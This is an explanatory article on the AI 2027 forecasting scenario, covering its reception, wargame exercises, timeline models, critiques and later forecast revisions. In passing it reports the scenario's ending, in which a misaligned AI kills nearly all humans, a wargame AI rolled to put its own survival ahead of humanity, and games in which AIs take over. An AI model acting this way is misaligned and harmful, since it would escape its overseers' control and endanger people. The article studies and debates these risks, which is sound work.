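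He also concluded that open-source AI would matter less than people hoped. The leading companies were a year or two ahead, he wrote, so an intelligence explosion lasting a year or two would be over before open models caught up. He expected that once AI became good at hacking, companies such as Meta and DeepSeek would come under pressure to stop releasing open models until they were sure nobody could misuse them that way.

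Alexander remained sceptical about how quickly superintelligence could automate the physical economy. The scenario's precedent is Willow Run, a factory that the American government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. AI 2027 supposes that superintelligence could transform industry to a comparable degree in one year. Alexander deferred to colleagues who had "done their homework", because he could object only from "vague heuristics".

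### Publicity and readership

Alexander called himself the project's "writer and the celebrity spokesperson". The interview with Patel was his first podcast, and he hoped his fame would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. He compared the arrangement to an aid expert discussing a famine with a concerned Hollywood actor. Soon afterwards he told readers of Astral Codex Ten that he would move most of his writing about AI to the project's blog for a while. By then he had written or co-written three posts there, on how quickly AI is learning to do longer tasks, on reactions to the scenario, and on why America would probably stay ahead of China. The team also held a question-and-answer session on his own blog.

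According to the post on reactions to *AI 2027*, the website had almost a million visitors and the Patel interview had 166,000 views within a few weeks. Probably well under a million people finished the story. Team members also gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. The authors had expected far less attention. Lifland told Filan that the response was around his 90th percentile, meaning he had thought there was only about a 10% chance of a bigger one.

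### The science-fiction objection

In the column that The Star reprinted, the New York Times columnist described AI 2027 as "rigorously researched science fiction". He thought the exercise worthwhile but objected that such stories may spook people more than they educate them. A writer who needs a dramatic plot may also overlook duller futures, such as one where AI mostly behaves well. Ali Farhadi, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research lab in Seattle, reviewed the scenario for the column. He said it did not seem grounded in scientific evidence or in how AI was developing.

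Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true but can make it easier to believe. The clearest case in AI 2027 is the race ending, where the AI kills nearly all humans in 2030 with biological weapons and hunts down the few survivors with drones. A reader could easily come away more certain of extinction than the people who described it. Lifland told Filan that he put the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone at less than 50%, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scene. He said it would take very little for a superintelligence to keep people alive.

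AI 2027 is written as a story because its authors think the alternative is vagueness. Lifland said that people often talk about AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that a concrete account gives others something definite to dispute. He also acknowledged that a story feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. Alexander compared the months between today's chatbots and AGI to transitional fossils. He told Patel that without an account of those months, people hear that AGI is three years away and think it is crazy. He wanted the ending to "feel earned" and said the hard part was also being right.

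To encourage disagreement, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also invited bets. In one, Jan Kulveit pays $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate by April 2028 as the 2021 essay was, and receives $100 if it doesn't. The project breaks even on average if it has a one in nine chance of winning. In the post on reactions to *AI 2027*, which Alexander wrote or co-wrote, the author jokes that these terms are "basically giving money away to Jan", a much less confident tone than the story's.

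These efforts had mixed results. Lifland told Filan that he was disappointed by how little high-quality work built on the scenario, given how many people had seen it. Many readers focused on the year in the title, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the *AI 2027* website saying they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

The case for concrete detail is good, but it doesn't depend on engaging prose. The spreadsheet alone impressed Alexander, and it already contained the sequence of events. His rewriting brought in more readers without adding evidence, so enjoying the story is no reason to believe it more. He complained in Astral Codex Ten that many people had missed the supplements, which he thought turned a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". The objection is largely right for readers who saw only the story.

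## What the scenario drew on: exercises, forecasts and reviewers

Much of *AI 2027* concerns how presidents and executives would react to events that have never happened. To explore this, the authors ran tabletop exercises, also called wargames, in which each participant acts for a government, a company or an AI while a facilitator decides what happens next. The *AI 2027* website lists about 25 of these exercises among the scenario's sources, along with feedback from more than 100 people. Readers might also look to the supplements for evidence, but the authors wrote some of them after settling most of the plot.

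### One session, step by step

The AI Futures Project designed its exercise for 8 to 14 people and four hours. Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a session with a dozen players. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had also reviewed a draft of AI 2027. He played after it was out, so his session can't have shaped the story, but it shows how the game works. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, fills in some of the rules. A session goes roughly like this:

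1. The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. China has stolen the AI's weights and is running its own copy.
2. Players take roles. Adler sat across from the US president and the chief of staff, and next to a man who was playing the entire AI safety community. The Montréal version also has China, the press and public, and the leading company's management and safety team. Players should do what their characters would really do, given what those characters know and want.
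3. One player takes the part of the AI and rolls dice for its values. Adler had this role, and his roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.
4. Play proceeds in rounds of about 30 minutes, each standing for one to three months. The AI becomes more capable every round, including at training its successors, and it improves at the pace set out in AI 2027.
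5. The facilitator, whom the Montréal group calls "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions. When the outcome is genuinely uncertain, the facilitator rolls dice.
6. Most sessions finish with the development of superintelligence.

The state of the world by then varies a lot between games. The AI Futures Project reports that the AI follows human intentions only in some games, and that governments sometimes fail to react, ceding power to the leading company. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

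The game begins in April 2027 because the authors consider this the last point in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene much before an AI company automates its research engineering, and that no AI company will soon have good enough security to keep China out. After April 2027, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance starts its version in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee. The later start probably reflects the authors' later forecasts.

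### What the exercises contributed

The AI Futures Project gives different counts of its exercises. Besides the figure of about 25, it says that "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people informed the scenario, and that it has run over 30 in all. The most likely explanation is that the team had run about 25 when it finished the scenario and has run more since, and that "more than a dozen" is an older or looser figure. Twenty-five sessions of 8 to 14 people would have had 200 to 350 places in total, which fits "hundreds" if few people came twice.

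None of these descriptions traces a particular event in the story to an exercise. The *AI 2027* website says more generally that running the games and researching the scenario forced its authors to be much more concrete than people usually are about AI, and that this gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape. If the earlier games also began with a superhuman coder and stolen weights, those two ideas can't have come from the games. The games may have informed later events, such as the government's growing control over OpenBrain or the bargaining between Washington and Beijing.

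The games are no evidence for the scenario's pace, because the AI advances on a schedule the authors set, whatever the players do. They also can't show how likely misalignment is, because a dice roll decides whether the AI is misaligned. The share of games that end badly therefore depends partly on the odds chosen for that roll.

The exercises could be better evidence about human behaviour, depending on who plays. Past participants include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists, who know the companies and Congress well. The list doesn't mention anyone from the Chinese government, whose decisions matter a great deal to the plot. People who agree to spend an afternoon on AI takeover may also take the idea more seriously than most officials would. The AI is even harder to play. Adler points out that the plans he came up with in the role were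 probably all worse than a real superintelligence's.

The facilitator's rulings are another weak point. One participant in a game run by the project wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies, but felt that the facilitator's limited time for making rulings constrained the simulation. Another participant played two later games with altered premises. In one, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, so it led an international pause and the humans won easily. In the other, China had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily because China had less computing power and too little influence to get the Americans to stop. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that the ending depends heavily on assumptions made before play begins.

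Outsiders can't properly check any of this, because the project has published no data on its games and describes them only in words like "most" and "sometimes". By contrast, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues published a study of Intelligence Rising, a similar game about an AI race, based on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. The AI 2027 exercises probably helped the authors find possibilities they had missed, but the exercises are weak evidence that the events in the story are likely.

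### How the supplements fed the story

Filan asked Lifland whether the authors had made their numerical forecasts first and then written a story to illustrate them. Lifland said it depended on the forecast.

The team did much of the compute work early and used it directly in the scenario. Compute figures are also easy to adjust late, since a somewhat larger or smaller data centre rarely changes the plot. The story has many such figures. In March 2027, for example, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, Agent-3. A footnote in *AI 2027* derives the number of copies from the model's assumed size, a speed 30 times that of human thought, and the 6% of OpenBrain's computing power devoted to running it.

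The AI goals supplement also came before the matching part of the story. It grew out of the authors' list of hypotheses about what a misaligned AI would want, and they wrote the hypothesis they thought most likely into the plot.

The timelines forecast, which covers when AI automates coding, and the takeoff forecast, which covers how quickly superintelligence follows, came later. Lifland said that changing the timeline or takeoff speed in the story would have taken a lot of work, so the authors made few changes. The takeoff forecast did affect the time between automated coding, automated research and superintelligence. Otherwise, the two papers mainly explained reasoning already in the scenario.

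The origin of the 2027 date for superhuman AI weakens Alexander's description of AI 2027 as research-backed, and the date is what matters most to many readers. Lifland said it came from Kokotajlo's view in 2024 that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require an AI to notice its mistakes, change its approach and keep making progress. Companies hadn't yet put much training into this skill, and Kokotajlo thought a few more tenfold increases might be enough. He also found that every benchmark he checked would reach its ceiling by 2027 if its trend continued. This is a reasonable argument, but it is an expert's hunch that came before the model.

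### The timelines model and titotal's critique

The timelines model relies on a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR gives AIs software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled human. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time. According to the METR figures on the *AI 2027* website, this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

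To predict from this trend when the superhuman coder will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how the trend will continue and how long a horizon such a coder requires. Lifland gave a 45% weight to exponential growth, in which each doubling takes as long as the last, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the one before, and 10% to slower growth.

He has two arguments for the superexponential curve. The first is that AI should eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Second, he thinks an AI needs fewer new skills to go from 100-year to 500-year tasks than from one-minute to five-minute tasks, because an AI that can do 100-year tasks must already be good at planning and correcting itself.

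This assumption can largely determine the answer. Suppose, to simplify, that the next doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it. All the doublings together then take

*d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … = *d* / (1 − *r*) months.

If *d* is four months and *r* is 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If *r* is 0.99, it takes 400 months, or more than 33 years. The formula doesn't include the length of task that AI can do today. The actual model is more complicated, and Lifland measures progress by what goes into AI research instead of by the calendar, but it has the same sensitivity. He told Filan that the method's two biggest limitations may be that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI must be to automate coding.

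In June 2025 the writer known as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which focused on this curve. titotal argued that the authors had little justification for it, that it forced an early date almost regardless of AI's current abilities, and that the model fitted past data poorly. titotal also found that a graph the authors had circulated to illustrate their forecast had not come from the model. titotal objected to presenting rough models as rigorous research and attaching them to a gripping story, but not to rough models as such.

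The authors accepted some of this criticism. In July 2025 they added a note to the *AI 2027* website saying that changes to the model had moved its median for the superhuman coder back by 1.5 years. In December they corrected the graph, saying they had made a mistake in generating the curve, and added a trajectory that the model had actually produced. Lifland told Filan that titotal had made some good points, and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems with the model earlier. But he rejected nearly all of titotal's argument against the value of this kind of forecasting and thought the critique too dismissive.

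Lifland is right that a rough model can be better than none, since it shows which assumptions the disagreement depends on. But his reply doesn't resolve titotal's main objection. In the newer model, Lifland gives about 90% weight to superexponential growth and sets the curve mostly from his intuitions about how hard each jump is, with a little weight on past data. He said his belief in the curve doesn't depend much on that data, so the model makes his judgement explicit but doesn't independently support it.

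### Reviewers and rewards

titotal and Johnson did in public what the authors had asked many others to do in private. The website's "over 100 people" who gave feedback include dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technical side. The AI Futures Project says elsewhere that "hundreds" reviewed the text, perhaps counting people who read a draft but had little to say. It names 79 who agreed to be thanked. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who recommended the scenario while noting that nobody has a crystal ball, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near. FutureSearch also supplied independent forecasts for the work on timelines, takeoff and revenue.

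Reviewers who agreed to be thanked didn't necessarily endorse the scenario. The authors haven't published the reviews, so readers can't tell which objections led them to change the text and which they rejected. The reviewing also didn't prevent the mistake in the graph.

The payments for corrections and alternative scenarios gave outsiders a reason to keep examining AI 2027 after publication. The AI Futures Project named three existing scenarios as examples of what would earn the $2,500 prize for an alternative: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. It offered the $250 reward only for criticism that would have led the authors to write a substantially different scenario.

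### Why 2027?

When the authors began writing, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the year by which he thought it had an even chance of arriving. By publication his median had moved to 2028. The other authors' medians were later, and Lifland's was about 2031. They kept 2027 partly because redating everything would have taken work, and partly because they still considered it the single most likely year, or close to it.

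The mode can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail. Imagine a forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. This forecaster could call 2027 the best single guess and still think there was a 70% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of that year.

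The title was defensible, but partly left over from what Kokotajlo believed in early 2024. Most people who see a year in a title will assume the authors expect the event by then, but at publication none of the median forecasts they had given for AGI was that early.

### Later forecasts and the 2025 predictions

The authors' forecasts moved later after publication, then sharply earlier. The forecasts are hard to compare because the milestones also changed. The timelines supplement was about the superhuman coder, but the authors later switched to the automated coder, a less demanding milestone. An AI company has reached it when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For AGI they now use "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence must beat the best human by twice as much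 as the best human beats the median one.

The table gives the medians Lifland reported to Filan. The interview came out in August 2026, but its forecasts date from early that year, and Lifland already thought they might be a little too late.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median at publication | Median in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Not given | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | 2030 |
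| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | Replaced by automated coder |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Not given | 2032 |
| Lifland | AGI | About 2031 | 2035 |
| Lifland | Superintelligence | Not given | About 2036 |

Lifland described his shift as one to three years, though his median forecast for AGI moved by four. His coding forecast moved two years later, but the new forecast was for an easier milestone, so the shift was larger than it seems. Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and both men's most likely year was around 2028 or 2029.

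The authors also checked the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and in July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. One of the scenario's numerical predictions, given in a footnote, was that coding agents in mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems.

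At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of real progress covers a little under eight months of the scenario. The superhuman coder, predicted for March 2027, 23 months after publication, would then arrive in about March 2028. At 75% it would arrive in about October 2027. These dates assume that progress stays at the same percentage of the predicted pace, which it may not, because the later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. The authors estimated the pace themselves, but the slower progress they found is evidence against the date in their title.

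"Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) reversed the direction of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, moving them earlier. Its authors now all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the earliest median among them was around the start of 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027, compared with the 20% that Kokotajlo gave AGI earlier in the year. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

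In September 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has an AI that is better at research than any human. The authors' current forecast for this milestone is close to that date again, after a period when they thought it was probably too early.
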